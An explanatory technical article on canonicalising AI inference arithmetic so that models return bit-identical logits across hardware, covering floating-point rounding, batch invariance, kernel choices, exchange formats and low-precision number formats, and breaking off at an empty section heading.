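# Canonicalisation of computation: making AI inference reproducible across hardware and software

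## What canonicalisation means and why machines disagree without it

Canonicalisation of computation is a method for making a calculation return exactly the same bits wherever it runs. Computers keep only a limited number of digits of each real number and round after nearly every step, so two programs that compute the same formula using different steps usually get slightly different results. To canonicalise the calculation, its users choose one sequence of steps, specify it completely, and require every other program to match its results bit for bit. The idea comes from scientific computing. In machine learning, it addresses the problem that the same trained model, given the same input, often produces different numbers on different chips, and occasionally different text.

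### Operations, kernels and logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Running a trained model is called inference. It turns a sequence of tokens into logits, which are scores for how well each token in the vocabulary would continue the text. Under greedy decoding, the software appends the token with the highest logit to the text and runs the model again.

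A model turns tokens into logits through a long chain of arithmetic. The software first looks up a list of numbers for each token. In each of dozens of layers, it then rescales the list, multiplies it by matrices of learned weights, and mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step). A last matrix product yields the logits. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are operations and whose connections carry arrays of numbers from one operation to the next.

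*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) divides the operations into element-wise ones and reductions. An element-wise operation, such as taking an exponential, treats each number separately. A reduction combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. For example, each entry of a matrix product is typically a sum of thousands of products. Two machines can disagree on a reduction even when both perform every addition correctly, whereas they disagree on an element-wise operation only if they compute the function itself differently, which happens with exponentials and square roots.

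The graph does not specify how a chip should carry out each operation. A kernel, a program that runs one operation on an accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU), determines this. Vendors' libraries contain many kernels for the same matrix product and choose among them based on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the chip. Each kernel divides the product into pieces differently, spreads them over thousands of arithmetic units and combines the partial sums.

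### Rounding and the order of addition

The default number format in deep learning, float32, stores a number in 32 bits as a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring float32 numbers grow as the numbers get larger. The gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1 and 64 around a billion. When the exact result of an addition falls between two float32 numbers, the processor rounds it to the nearest one.

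*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) gives an example in which the order of operations changes a float32 result. Adding 0.5 to 10⁹ gives 10⁹, because the exact answer, 1,000,000,000.5, is far closer to 10⁹ than to any other float32 value. Subtracting 10⁹ then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, 10⁹ − 10⁹ is exactly 0, and adding 0.5 gives 0.5.

(0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ = 0, but 0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) = 0.5

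Both calculations follow the rounding rule at every step, but they round different intermediate results. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that moving the brackets can change the sum.

The number of possible answers grows quickly as sums get longer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a script takes eight numbers whose exact total is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, all smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ in size. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of a million random numbers in the more precise 64-bit format and saw the sums change by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

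A plain loop on one processor core adds from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. On parallel hardware, a grouping such as (a + b) + (c + d) is faster because two units can work at once, and how far a program splits the sum depends on how many units are available. Xie and colleagues list further causes. Compilers may turn (a + b)·c into a·c + b·c, or replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Mathematical libraries also return different last digits for a logarithm.

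Most of these differences don't change the text a model generates, since a change in the seventh digit of a logit rarely alters which logit is highest. Greedy decoding picks a different token when a numerical difference exceeds the decision margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Every later step then starts from different text, so the outputs diverge. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case at the 280th generated token of a run, where a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and two candidate tokens swapped ranks.

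### Determinism, batch invariance and cross-platform reproducibility

Engineers use "deterministic" and "reproducible" loosely for three different properties. Run-to-run determinism means that the same program on the same machine gives the same bits each time. Batch invariance means that a request gives the same bits whatever other requests the server processes with it. Cross-platform reproducibility means that different hardware or software gives the same bits.

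Even a single matrix product can come out differently depending on how it is computed. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time, so the kernel is deterministic from run to run. The lab then computed the first row of a product alone, and again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows do not affect the first, yet the two results differed by as much as 1669.25. The inputs were extreme, with products of up to a million that largely cancelled, which magnifies rounding error. Repeating either calculation gave the same bits, so the difference came from the batch size, which changed how the kernel split the sum. The lab adds that a different GPU or software version may also change the result.

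A user who sends the same prompt to a commercial model twice can get different answers, because a busy server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other people send at the same time.

Even run-to-run determinism needs checking. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a common total in whatever order they finish, so the result can vary between runs. This is the standard explanation for varying output, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects it for language models because the forward pass normally contains no atomic additions. That holds for most kernels, but Cankaya found log-probabilities that changed between repeated runs of one compressed version of Qwen3-8B and traced the cause to a kernel that did use them. The variation disappeared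 with a different kernel for the same compressed format. The flipped token in Qi and colleagues' run came from a similar test on an NVIDIA H100, with one prompt, one request at a time and greedy decoding. The default attention routine from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, produced different texts when the test was repeated, and disabling it made all runs identical.

Determinism and batch invariance on one chip do not guarantee that other machines will produce the same results. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the accelerator in Apple's M1 processor returns the same bytes across repeats, recompilations and fresh processes, regardless of the batch size or a request's place in the batch. But the accelerator returns different bits when the graph computes (a + b) + c instead of a + (b + c). Using machines from the same vendor does not guarantee matching results either.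 *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's cuDNN documentation does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across chip architectures for any routine.

Machines can also agree without batch invariance. Cankaya ran the same model on A100 cards from two cloud providers, one a plug-in card and the other a server module, and the outputs matched exactly under equal conditions. Changing the batch size generally changed the output bits. Such differences therefore come from chip design and software rather than differences between individual chips.

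### What 75 platforms returned

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) made the broadest measurement of disagreement between machines, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran trained image classifiers on the same inputs, with the same software version (Google's TensorFlow 2.5.0), across 75 hardware configurations in two commercial clouds and their own laboratory. They then grouped the platforms whose final output vectors agreed in every bit, and found up to 26 groups where in theory there should have been one.

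Each of the 64 platforms that computed on ordinary processors (CPUs) was deterministic from run to run, but together they fell into between 3 and 16 classes, depending on the model. The main cause was the width of the processors' vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A chip that handles 512 bits at a time groups a sum differently from one that handles 256. The number of cores also mattered. In one experiment, raising it from 2 to 32 reduced the number of classes from five to three, because the work per core became too small for the widest instructions and newer chips used the same narrower ones as older chips.

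The remaining 11 platforms used GPUs, and no two of them agreed. Of 99 GPU outputs, 39 were not deterministic. The cause was a speed test that the software runs before the first inference. It times several algorithms for each convolution (the operation that slides a small filter across an image) and keeps the fastest. Each algorithm is timed only once, so brief congestion in the machine can change which one is chosen. In 33 repetitions on one P100 card, Schlögl and colleagues observed six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. TensorFlow has a setting that skips the test and always uses the first algorithm available, but different GPUs support different algorithms, so the setting cannot make two GPU models agree.

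Changing the precision reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it. One classifier gave nine distinct outputs across CPU platforms in 32-bit arithmetic, four in 64-bit and three in 16-bit. The classifier rarely changed its label for a natural image. Accuracy scores count only labels, which explains how the numerical differences go unnoticed. The study covers convolutional networks under one software version, and a typical language model has no direct counterpart to the speed tests that choose between convolution algorithms. Vector width and core count are more likely to matter for language models, since they can affect any parallel sum.

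### One answer by agreement

Suppose a model stands for some function F in exact real-number arithmetic. Many programs would compute F if no step ever rounded. In floating point each of them computes a slightly different function, and nothing in F says which is the right one. Canonicalisation consists in choosing. The canonical form C fixes

- the graph: which basic operations run, on which inputs, and how they connect;
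- the precision: the number format of every value and the exact result of every basic operation, including functions such as the exponential;
- the order: the sequence or tree in which every reduction adds its terms.

Once all of this is fixed, C assigns exactly one string of bits to each input x. An implementation I conforms if I(x) and C(x) are bitwise identical for every permitted x. The two results then have the same hash, which is a short digital fingerprint.

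The requirement applies to the results, so implementations can differ in how they compute them. The entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them in any order or in parallel. Only the additions within each entry have to follow the prescribed order. A slow, simple program can define the correct results, and a faster one can compute them in practice. Revol and Théveny (2013) allow for this in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, where they define numerical reproducibility as getting bitwise identical results that someone has specified, for example through a reference implementation, "which can be slow".

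Reproducibility is different from accuracy. A canonical answer is merely the one that the parties agreed on, and it may be less accurate than what some of the machines would have produced on their own. The correctly rounded result of the entire calculation, meaning the representable number nearest to the exact answer, would be unique without any convention, but for most calculations nobody knows an efficient way to compute it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from the AI company Gensyn. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers, called subnormals, with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Gensyn's library RepOps therefore replaces subnormals with zero on all hardware, which loses information that most of the hardware could have kept.

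Different groups can also make different choices. RepOps forbids the fused multiply-add, while RepDL, a Microsoft Research library with the same purpose, allows it. Each library is designed to give the same bits on every machine it supports, but there is no reason to expect the two libraries' results to match.

Qi and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They call a request's execution canonical when it follows a repeatable plan within one deployment, with hardware, software and batch size held constant; another deployment may return different bits. Compiler writers use the word more loosely, for rewriting code into a regular shape that later optimisations can recognise, such as turning x + x into x * 2. *Operation Canonicalization*, from the documentation of the widely used compiler framework MLIR, describes the process as best-effort and states that MLIR has no formally defined canonical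 form. Such a rewrite can even change the result's bits. Replacing x + 0 with x is harmless for integers, but in floating point it changes the sign bit when x is negative zero, because negative zero plus zero is positive zero.

### Who needs identical bits

Software testers were among the first to want reproducible results. If a program's output differs from the reference and rounding alone could explain the difference, the tester can't tell whether the program has a bug. Widening the tolerance lets real bugs through. Shanmugavelu and colleagues point to the quantum-chemistry program CP2K, some of whose tests tolerate deviations of only 10⁻¹⁴, which is smaller than the differences caused by shuffling the order of the sums.

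Auditors want to replay a computation and compare the result with the original. The precedent is the "reproducible build" in free software. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that anyone who starts such a build from the declared source code and tools obtains the same program file, bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues applied this principle to training by publishing a language model with its data and intermediate states, so that an outsider can recompute any single training step on an ordinary computer and check it against the record.

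In reinforcement learning, one program (the sampler) generates answers with the current model, and another (the trainer) adjusts the weights as if it had generated those answers itself. When their arithmetic differs, that assumption is slightly wrong at every token. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment on mathematics problems, when nobody corrected for the mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit, but a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

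A client who rents computing power may want to know that the provider did the work. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, the client gives the same job to several providers and is certain to get the right result as long as at least one is honest. If they disagree, a referee narrows the dispute to one operation and recomputes only that. The scheme works only if honest providers return identical bits, since otherwise an honest provider with a different GPU would look the same as a cheat.

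Agreements between rival states to restrain AI development raise the same problem with higher stakes. An inspector could pick computations from a monitored data centre, re-run them and compare the results. Cankaya argues that if the comparison has to allow for rounding differences, the operator can use that allowance to hide messages in the outputs or unreported work on the machines. Cankaya proposes recording the conditions of the original run and emulating the chip's arithmetic. This is an alternative to canonicalisation that leaves the operator's software unchanged.

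### From weather models to language models

Revol and Théveny report complaints in the weather-forecasting literature as early as 1994 about sums that change from run to run. The first version of the Java programming language went a long way towards a canonical form by allowing only two number formats and one rounding mode, forbidding fused multiply-add, and requiring left-to-right evaluation. In 1998 William Kahan, a leading authority on floating-point arithmetic, attacked the design, chiefly because it gave up longer formats where the hardware offered them and omitted the handling of floating-point exceptions. Proposals followed to relax the rules while keeping strict arithmetic as an option. The dispute is an early example of a trade-off that recurs throughout the subject. Getting identical results everywhere means giving up capabilities that only the better machines have.

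Parallel computers made the question pressing again. In April 2013 James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen presented a fast method for computing sums that give the same result in any order. Slides for *ReproBLAS*, a library of basic linear algebra routines, cited it later that year. Intel meanwhile added a reproducible mode to its mathematical library, but the mode worked only within one executable and with a constant number of threads, conditions that Revol and Théveny called "rather stringent". In *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) developed the order-independent method further. They listed contracts among its uses, for example when several parties must agree on a simulation of a building's safety in an earthquake.

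Deep-learning developers adopted the simpler approach of fixing the order of operations. Arun and colleagues credit RepDL, whose code Microsoft published in 2023, as the first open-source library to make neural-network operations reproducible this way. They built RepOps on the same approach so that it could run current language models. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same bits in any batch. The developers of the serving software SGLang adopted them the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The kernels don't guarantee the same bits across different chips. Work on cross-platform reproducibility continued with Gensyn's auditable training run in September 2026. Two months later, *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026)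 reported a language-model engine that avoids floating-point rounding altogether and produces the same hash of the logits on ARM and x86-64, the two main families of processors.

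## Fixing the graph of operations and its inputs

A model's published description gives a formula for each operation, such as normalisation or attention. A canonical form has to break these operations into steps that leave an implementer no choices. Xie and colleagues break them into what they call basic operations: additions, multiplications, divisions, square roots, and functions such as the exponential and the logarithm. Two programs with the same graph of basic operations round the same intermediate results, provided each basic operation returns the same value for the same inputs in both programs.

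### One formula, several graphs

Batch normalisation, a common step in image classifiers, shifts and rescales each number x that passes through it. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, documents it as

(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) · w + b

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance saved from training, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, w and b are learned weights, and s is the square root. Xie and colleagues point out that the libraries underneath PyTorch may compute the formula in other ways. They may divide w by s first and multiply the result by x − μ, or they may multiply out the bracket, which leaves a factor w/s and an offset b − μ·w/s. (The paper's printed offset omits the w, which makes the forms unequal.) Multiplying out can be faster because the software can compute the factor and the offset before any input arrives.

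The three forms are equal in exact arithmetic. The table shows their values for x = 100, μ = 99, s = 3, w = 3 and b = −0.22, with the result of every operation rounded to three significant decimal digits. The exact answer is 0.78.

| Form | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ((x − μ) / s) · w + b | 1 / 3 = 0.333; 0.333 · 3 = 0.999; 0.999 − 0.22 | 0.779 |
| (w / s) · (x − μ) + b | 3 / 3 = 1; 1 · 1 = 1; 1 − 0.22 | 0.780 |
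| (w / s) · x + (b − μ · w / s) | 1 · 100 = 100; −0.22 − 99 = −99.2; 100 − 99.2 | 0.800 |

The multiplied-out form does worst here because x and μ are both large and nearly cancel, so the error from rounding the offset is a noticeable fraction of the small result. Float32 has the same problem, but in later digits.

In RepDL, each function name stands for exactly one graph of operations. The functions keep PyTorch's names and parameters, so repdl.nn.conv2d replaces torch.nn.conv2d. If a second graph for the same formula is in common use, it gets a different function name. A model written with RepDL's functions therefore specifies its graph as well as its mathematics.

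### Rewrites that the source code does not show

A compiler may change the graph of operations that a programmer wrote. Xie and colleagues switch off every compiler option that permits unsafe mathematical rewrites, such as expanding (a + b)·c, except the one that contracts a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add (FMA). They allow FMA because modern processors support it and it is both faster and more precise.

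The exception is safe for a running sum of products, because each step adds one product to a total and can be fused in only one way. It is less safe for expressions such as a·b + c·d, where a compiler can fuse the addition with either product and the other product is rounded separately. Code from two compilers that both contract this expression can therefore return different bits. A stricter rule is to write each FMA explicitly and turn off automatic contraction.

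Cankaya ran into several hidden rewrites while building the emulator mentioned earlier, which has to copy every rounding step of the GPU. One was in RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many language models, which divides a list of numbers by the square root of their mean square and multiplies each by a learned weight. NVIDIA's compiler had replaced a division with multiplication by the reciprocal, which can change the result. In three-digit arithmetic, 3 / 3 is 1, but 3 · 0.333 is 0.999. Another rewrite merged a multiplication in one function with an addition in another, so the chip rounds once where someone reading the source code would count two roundings.

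Operator fusion changes the graph on a larger scale by combining several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results can stay on the chip instead of being written to memory and read back. Many models store those results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, while the kernels add in float32. Writing a float32 total to memory as bfloat16 rounds it, and a fused kernel that skips the write may skip the rounding too. Cankaya had to convert values to bfloat16 exactly where the GPU did, for instance just before the attention kernel. The position of a conversion also matters within a single operation. The RMSNorm that Cankaya emulated normalises in float32, converts to bfloat16, and only then multiplies by the weight. Multiplying before converting would follow the same formula but give different bits, so a canonical graph has to list format conversions as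 separate operations.

### Softmax in blocks

Attention can be computed with more different graphs than any other part of the model. For each token, the model computes a score Sⱼ against every token j that it may attend to. Softmax then turns each score into a weight by dividing its exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. To avoid overflow, programs first subtract the largest score m from every score. The direct method passes over the scores twice, once to find m and once to sum the exponentials.

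FlashAttention-2, the attention kernel that Cankaya emulated, reads the scores only once, in blocks. It keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output O, and uses powers of two, with the conversion factor already in the scores. It starts from m₀ = −∞, ℓ₀ = 0 and O₀ = 0. Block i then updates all three:

- mᵢ = max(mᵢ₋₁, largest Sⱼ in block i)
- αᵢ = 2^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ)
- ℓᵢ = αᵢ · ℓᵢ₋₁ + Σ 2^(Sⱼ − mᵢ)
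- Oᵢ = αᵢ · Oᵢ₋₁ + Σ 2^(Sⱼ − mᵢ) · vⱼ

The sums run over the tokens j in block i, and vⱼ is the list of numbers that token j contributes to the output. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

The factor αᵢ corrects the old terms for the new maximum. Since 2^(Sⱼ − mᵢ₋₁) · 2^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) = 2^(Sⱼ − mᵢ), the result equals that of the two-pass method in exact arithmetic. With rounding, the two results can differ. For example, suppose a token in the first block has score 0 and the running maximum rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.6. In three-digit arithmetic, the two-pass method gives the token the weight 2^(−0.6) = 0.660 before the final division. The block-wise method multiplies the token's contribution by 2^(−0.3) = 0.812 twice, which gives 0.659.

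The size of the difference depends on the data. If the largest score lies in the first block, every later α is exactly 1 and the corrections change nothing. If the scores keep climbing, the early terms are rounded again each time the maximum rises. A canonical form for block-wise attention therefore has to fix the block size, the order of the blocks and the instructions for each update. In Cankaya's case, NVIDIA's compiler merged a multiplication and an addition in the update of ℓ, so the chip multiplied the old sum by α and added the first new exponential with one FMA. Kernels that divide a long context among parallel workers add another level of choice.

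### What ONNX and StableHLO leave open

Developers can already record a model's graph in a standard file format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which is used to move trained models between frameworks. It represents a model as an acyclic graph, stored as a list in which each operation comes after the ones it depends on. Every operator belongs to a numbered set. Once the project has published an operator as stable, later versions must not change its meaning. Software that doesn't support all of a model's operators must reject the model.

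These rules settle which operators run and how they connect, but not the arithmetic inside each operator. ONNX's *Adding a Function Body Definition for an Operator* describes how some operators come with a function body, a decomposition into simpler operators for software that has no version of its own. This body doesn't supply the detailed graph a canonical form needs, because it is only a fallback and any runtime may substitute an optimised kernel. The specification also states that a model without random operators is expected to give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but this is part of its description of models as functions without memory. It deliberately prescribes no method of execution, so two runtimes can both follow ONNX and return different bits.

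StableHLO is a lower-level set of operations that frameworks use to pass models to compilers. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* is more exact about single steps. It defines batch normalisation at inference as a short program that subtracts the mean, divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, multiplies by the scale and adds the offset. PyTorch's documentation gives the same form. Addition, division and square root follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

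StableHLO leaves the order of additions in a sum to the implementation. Its "reduce" operation may combine the numbers along any binary tree that keeps them in sequence, so an implementation can move the brackets but not swap the terms. There are 5 such trees for four numbers and 4,862 for ten. OpenXLA acknowledges that results are certain to agree across implementations only if the operation is associative, which floating-point addition is not. StableHLO defines matrix products through the same operation, so their order of additions can vary too. A program can specify the number formats for a product's inputs and its running total, but not the tree. Software that doesn't support the specified combination of formats should raise an error instead of using another.

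In quantised models, which store numbers as small integers with a scale factor, StableHLO leaves even the choice of operations to the implementation. One machine may convert the integers to floating point, calculate and convert back, while another works in integers throughout. StableHLO has an instruction that stops a compiler from moving operations past a given point, which helps prevent some of the hidden rewrites. But it doesn't guarantee numerical accuracy, so following the specification isn't enough to ensure that a program produces particular bits.

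### Filling the gaps with fixed kernels

A compiler can make the choices that the exchange format leaves open. Gensyn's *Internals* describes a compiler that starts from an ONNX file and uses two intermediate languages built with MLIR. The compiler uses the first to identify which operations need a RepOps kernel and the second to generate a PyTorch program that calls those kernels. Each kernel adds numbers in a fixed order and contains its own versions of functions such as the exponential, so a given ONNX operator leads to the same arithmetic on every supported chip. Users can turn off the RepOps kernels and use PyTorch's standard ones, which are faster but do not give the same results across hardware.

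With this design, the canonical form consists of the ONNX file and the kernels, and the kernels change over time. The kernels in version 0.8.0 of Gensyn's inference software accumulate with FMA instructions, contrary to the RepOps rule against FMA described earlier. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* lists a fused RMSNorm among that version's speed improvements and warns that it may not reproduce some results recorded with earlier versions. Checking an old run may therefore require the old kernels, so a record of the run must identify the kernel version as well as the model and the library.

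### Ties, expert routing and random draws

Some steps in a model choose between items instead of calculating a number, and these need a rule for ties. In greedy decoding, for example, the two highest logits can be exactly equal. This happens easily in bfloat16, where the values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart and any two logits that round to the same value are tied. The usual rule is to choose the token with the lower index in the vocabulary.

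A tie-breaking rule ensures that machines choose the same token only if the candidates are tied on every machine. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three GPU models after fixing the arithmetic of all matrix products involving learned weights. For Qwen3-4B on a set of school mathematics problems, one token out of 381,426 differed. On the H100, the two best candidates were exactly tied in float32, and the software correctly returned the lower token number. On the A100 and the L40S, one candidate was ahead by about 0.000004. The difference came from the attention kernel, which the researchers had not fixed.

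Ties can cause larger differences in mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts tie for the last spot, the choice between them determines which weights are applied to the token, so the results can differ by much more than the last digit. StableHLO's sorting operation has an option that keeps equal items in their original order. With this option on and the experts listed by number, the router picks the lower-numbered expert in a tie.

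The router's operations can also be arranged in more than one way. In the Qwen3 code that Cankaya inspected, the router applies softmax to all the scores in float32, picks the top experts, and rescales their weights to add up to 1. The program then adds the experts' outputs in order of expert number. Picking the top experts first and applying softmax only to their scores gives the same weights in exact arithmetic. With rounding, the weights can differ in their last digits. Ties can differ too, because softmax may round two slightly different scores to the same value.

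Most chatbots draw each token at random according to its probability rather than decoding greedily, so a canonical form has to make the draw repeatable. Fixing the seed is not enough, because different implementations can produce different bits from it. StableHLO's random-bit operation always returns the same bits for the same starting state within one implementation, but OpenXLA does not guarantee the same bits across implementations. This is true even when the program names the algorithm, because the specification lets each implementation use its own variant of the two it lists, Threefry and Philox. Xie and colleagues describe a PyTorch method that gives each processor thread its own generator, seeded from a base seed and the thread's number. The draws are repeatable as long as the same thread handles the same item, so the assignment of work to threads must also be fixed. Threefry and Philox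 compute each random number from a key and a counter. A canonical form can derive the key from the request and the counter from the token's position, so that the draw does not depend on which thread makes it.

The procedure that turns a random number into a token must also be fixed. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator returns 0.6. A program that adds up the probabilities in the order A, B, C passes 0.6 at B. A program that starts with the least likely token reaches 0.5 after C and B, and passes 0.6 at A. Both programs sample from the right distribution, but they produce different texts from the same seed.

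### The same input, token by token

These measures fail if the machines receive different inputs, which can happen unnoticed. Before chat software converts a user's message to tokens, it wraps the message in markers and standard instructions, using a chat template that comes with the model. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests that lasted past midnight, supposedly identical runs started from different tokens. As a result, outputs differed between GPUs for up to 37.60% of prompts in cases where none would otherwise have differed.

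The effect looked like a hardware problem. It appeared between GPUs and between seeds on one GPU, in both the ordinary software and the corrected versions. The researchers then set the date in the template to a constant for all their reported experiments. The other two models' templates contained no date. An experimenter can catch this kind of error by comparing the token sequences, or their hashes, before comparing outputs.

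Besides the date, the template in Gensyn's software takes descriptions of the tools that the model may call and, for some models, a setting that turns visible reasoning on or off. When a model calls a tool, such as a web search, the tool's output becomes part of the next input. Gensyn's software cannot make a search engine return the same page twice, so it leaves it to the application to record the exact output and feed it back in the re-run.

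The weights are also an input, and they have to match in the format the machine actually uses, since a compressed copy contains different numbers. ONNX lets a model file include a hash for weights stored separately but doesn't require one. It also lets a file list a stored weight among the model's inputs, and the runtime may then let a caller replace its value. Constants that nobody should override therefore belong only in the list of stored values.

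## Fixing number formats and elementary functions

Two machines that run the same graph on the same tokens can still get different results from a single operation, for example if one keeps fewer digits of a product or approximates the exponential differently. The precision part of a canonical form has to prevent these differences.

### Formats from 32 bits down to 4

A format's exponent bits determine the range of its numbers, and its significand bits, which hold the significant digits, determine how close together the numbers are. All but the smallest numbers have a leading digit of 1, which the formats do not store, so float32 needs only 23 bits for its 24 significant digits. Each format in the table also has one sign bit.

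| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8, type E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8, type E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4, type E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first systems to train models in 16 bits used FP16. Training turned out to benefit from a wider range, which led to bfloat16 (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*). TF32 is an input format for NVIDIA's matrix units, which read float32 numbers and keep only 10 of their 23 fraction bits.

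FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block formats extend its range by giving a group of numbers a common scale factor. In MXFP4, which Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) define in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, 32 four-bit numbers share an eight-bit power-of-two scale, so each number takes 4.25 bits on average. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an FP8 scale, plus a float32 scale for the whole array, according to Modal's *block quants*. Converting a model to MXFP4 generally gives different weights from converting it to NVFP4, so calling a model "4-bit" does not specify its weights.

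Two number formats can have the same bit layout but assign different values to the same byte. P3109, a working group of the standards body IEEE, is drafting a standard for small formats. One of its 8-bit formats has 4 exponent bits and 3 stored significand bits, like the E4M3 format of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group. But the byte 01000000 means 2 in OCP's format and 1 in P3109's, because the exponents have different offsets. The byte 10000000 is negative zero in OCP's format, while P3109 uses it for NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation). A canonical form therefore has to cite the specification that defines each format.

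### Weights, activations and accumulators

A matrix product involves at least three number formats: one for the weights, one for the activations (the numbers that pass from one operation to the next) and one for the accumulator, which holds the running total. The accumulator's format can matter most. Adding 1 a thousand times gives 1,000 in float32 but 256 in bfloat16. Above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258. Ties are usually rounded to the number whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 256, so the total stops growing.

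Converting a number to a wider format is exact, whereas converting it to a narrower one usually rounds it. The graph already lists where each conversion happens, but the canonical form must also specify the conversion rule.

Programs use several rules to convert numbers to a smaller format. Bfloat16 is the upper half of float32, so a program can convert a float32 number by dropping its lower 16 bits. This turns 2.71828 into 2.703125, while rounding to the nearest value gives 2.71875. Overflow also needs a rule, because OCP requires hardware to support two ways of converting a number that is too large for FP8. In E4M3, one turns 1,000 into 448 and the other turns it into NaN.

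Rounding through an intermediate format can also change the result. For example, rounding 2.3499 to two significant digits gives 2.3, but rounding it to three digits first gives 2.35, a tie that then rounds to 2.4. Similarly, converting a float32 value to FP8 through bfloat16 can give a different byte from converting it directly.

Some training systems use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. The P3109 draft makes this repeatable by treating the random bits as an input to the operation, but it defines three variants, so a canonical form has to specify one. For example, if a positive number lies 45% of the way from one representable value to the next, and two random bits encode the number 2, variant A rounds down and variant C rounds up.

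### What IEEE 754 guarantees

IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add (FMA). This means the result must be the exact answer, rounded once. Chips that follow the standard therefore return the same bits for these operations if they use the same format and rounding rule. Cooper and colleagues rely on this for their matrix products, which use only ordinary FMA instructions and avoid the matrix units, whose internal arithmetic NVIDIA does not document.

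An FMA and a separate multiplication and addition can both be correct and still give different results. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.01 · 1.01 is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0. An FMA keeps all the digits of the product until the subtraction and returns 0.0001.

FMA doesn't change the total in a float32 accumulator if each product fits exactly into float32. The product of two bfloat16 numbers does, as long as it stays within float32's normal range, because each number has 8 significant bits and their product has at most 16. But the product of a float32 activation and a bfloat16 weight can have 32 significant bits, more than float32's 24, so the canonical form has to specify whether to use FMA.

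The standard does not require correct rounding for functions such as the exponential, logarithm and sine. *CORE-MATH* (2023) counts 39 such functions in the 2019 edition, which only recommends them. *Reproducible floating-point results* (2025), a proposal for C++, notes that the C language doesn't require correct rounding for them either. Two mathematical libraries can therefore comply with both standards and return different values for the same exponential. Processors also have fast approximate instructions that the guarantee doesn't cover. Xie and colleagues note that the approximate reciprocal instruction varies in precision between x86 processors.

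IEEE 754 also allows many bit patterns for NaN. An invalid operation such as 0/0 typically produces a NaN with the sign bit set on x86 processors and clear on ARM processors. The two hashes then differ even though both machines followed the standard. A canonical form can avoid this by replacing every NaN with one chosen pattern. P3109's formats have only one NaN and one zero.

### Lower precision than the program asked for

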